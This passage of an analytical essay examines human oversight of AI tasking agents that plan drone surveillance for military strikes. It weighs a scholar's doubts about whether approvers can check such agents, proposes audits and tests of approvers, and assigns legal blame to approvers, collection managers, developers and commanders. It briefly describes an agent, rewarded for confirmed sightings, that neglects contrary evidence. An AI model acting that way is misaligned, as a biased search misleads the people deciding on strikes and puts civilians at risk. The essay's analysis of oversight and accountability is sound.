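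Advance instructions are weakest when the situation changes. The officer may not have thought of a packing house, or the drone may find something that none of the instructions cover. An agent can preserve human judgement by asking a person at that point, but only if it recognises that it should ask.

### People who oversee the agents

Davidovic calls human oversight a serious objection, and agrees that true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. But she does not think people can provide it. The agents process too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow, and she finds it hard to imagine checking them, even afterwards, without another agent. The human would then be judging whether the software seems to be working properly rather than whether a shed contains rockets, and would need different training.

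Her argument is strong against supervising every decision in real time. A system that takes 1,200 looks a day takes one every 72 seconds. If it rejects nine candidates for each one it chooses, a supervisor would have to consider 12,000 possible looks a day, or about one every seven seconds without a break.

The argument is weaker against narrower checks. An approver needs to follow only the looks at the compound, which fit on one page, rather than all 1,200. A random-number table can pick the audit looks, so they do not depend on a second agent. The analyst would study pictures of farmers and trucks, the same kind of evidence that decides the strike.

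Her minimum standard could also be tested, though she does not propose this. A command could add old files, unannounced, to the approvers' workload, some with a full day's coverage and others with the daylight evidence removed. If approvers sent back many more of the incomplete files, their judgement would help to explain which buildings were hit. If they approved both kinds equally often, Davidovic's description of them would be accurate.

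Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic, because militaries are already building and buying them. She wants governments to stop relying on human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot serve as one, and to put more effort into testing, including testing people and machines together. She would also limit how far a person's judgement can be from the outcome. Her warning about "window-dressing" is sound, but in many commands the approver may be the only person who both sees the target file and can stop the strike. Giving up on that person's judgement would be risky unless something else could replace it.

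### The law on individual fault

Individuals would rarely be criminally liable for failing to collect evidence that nobody thought to collect. The ICTY committee wrote that an unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who knew that the agent never scheduled daytime observation, and kept using it for buildings whose status was in doubt, might be reckless. A commander who never considered the gap would probably be negligent at most. The state can be responsible for a violation by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty.

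Just Security suggests that Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which covers dereliction of duty, is a more realistic basis for prosecution. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, and negligence can be enough. When evidence was never collected, the duty is hard to identify. If standing orders require a daylight flight over every doubtful building, an officer who skips it has plainly failed to perform a duty. Without such an order, the prosecutor has to argue that "everything feasible" included that flight. Written collection rules would therefore make the flight more likely and make it easier to hold people responsible for skipping it.

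### Where to place responsibility

The approver is the obvious person to blame, because Article 57 applies directly to people who decide on an attack, and the approver can refuse. An approver who reads that no drone flew by day, has time to wait and permits the strike anyway deserves much of the blame. The case for blame is weaker if the missing hours were not visible in the file. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Davidovic cites, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. Blaming only the approver could put them in that position, and would leave the agent's objective unchanged for the next strike.

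The collection manager is closer to the gap in collection and may be the only person who saw the afternoon request. If the manager refused it without recording why, or approved a plan with no daylight coverage of a target due to be struck, that is a fairly specific fault. But the manager may not have known the strike schedule, and an agent may have written the requirements without showing them to anyone. It is also uncertain whether planning collection counts as planning an attack under Article 57. Just Security spreads the duty to verify among targeting officers, lawyers and the commanders who approve strikes. It also notes that a legal review based on stale data would not have revealed the basic error at Minab. A review based on night video would not have revealed it either.

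Developers can cause the same omission in thousands of files. A company is clearly at fault if it rewards its agent for confirmed sightings, or if it learns in testing that the agent neglects contrary evidence and doesn't disclose this. Military law does little to hold the company responsible because Article 92 covers only uniformed service members. Contractors also have a defence in American courts against claims over faulty designs if they follow reasonably precise government specifications and disclose the dangers they know about.

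Government policy also reduces developers' control. Arms Control Today describes a Pentagon order for a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier switching off their software during a war, but it also means a company that discovers a bias may need permission to fix it. Once the company has reported the fault, responsibility for any delay should pass to the officials who can approve the repair.

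The commander who authorised the delegation is usually the best person to hold responsible for a bias that recurs across targets. That commander can set the agent's goal, require daylight looks, reserve flights for audits, and keep the agent away from doubtful buildings, and none of the others can do all of this. Holding the commander responsible also matches the ICTY committee's view that a commander must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system. A command that delegates the work to software still has that duty, and should be able to show that it tested what the agent leaves out.

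The doctrine of command responsibility is of limited use here. Just Security describes it as covering commanders who knew of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Under the Rome Statute, the conscious-disregard test applies to civilian superiors, while military commanders can be liable if they should have known. Both tests require that the commander's subordinates committed a crime. If everyone honestly believed that the shed held rockets, there may be no crime, and an AI agent is not a subordinate who can commit one.

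Senior leaders might also argue that they relied on others. The ICTY committee advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, since officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. A commander who adopted a tasking agent has less of an excuse, because they had the chance to decide what it should look for and how to check it. But someone far from the war may have made those decisions. When the deputy defense secretary tells every branch to adopt Maven, a regional commander may inherit settings that only the Pentagon can change. The official with authority over those settings should answer for them, and the regional commander should answer for using the system on targets it was not fit to assess.
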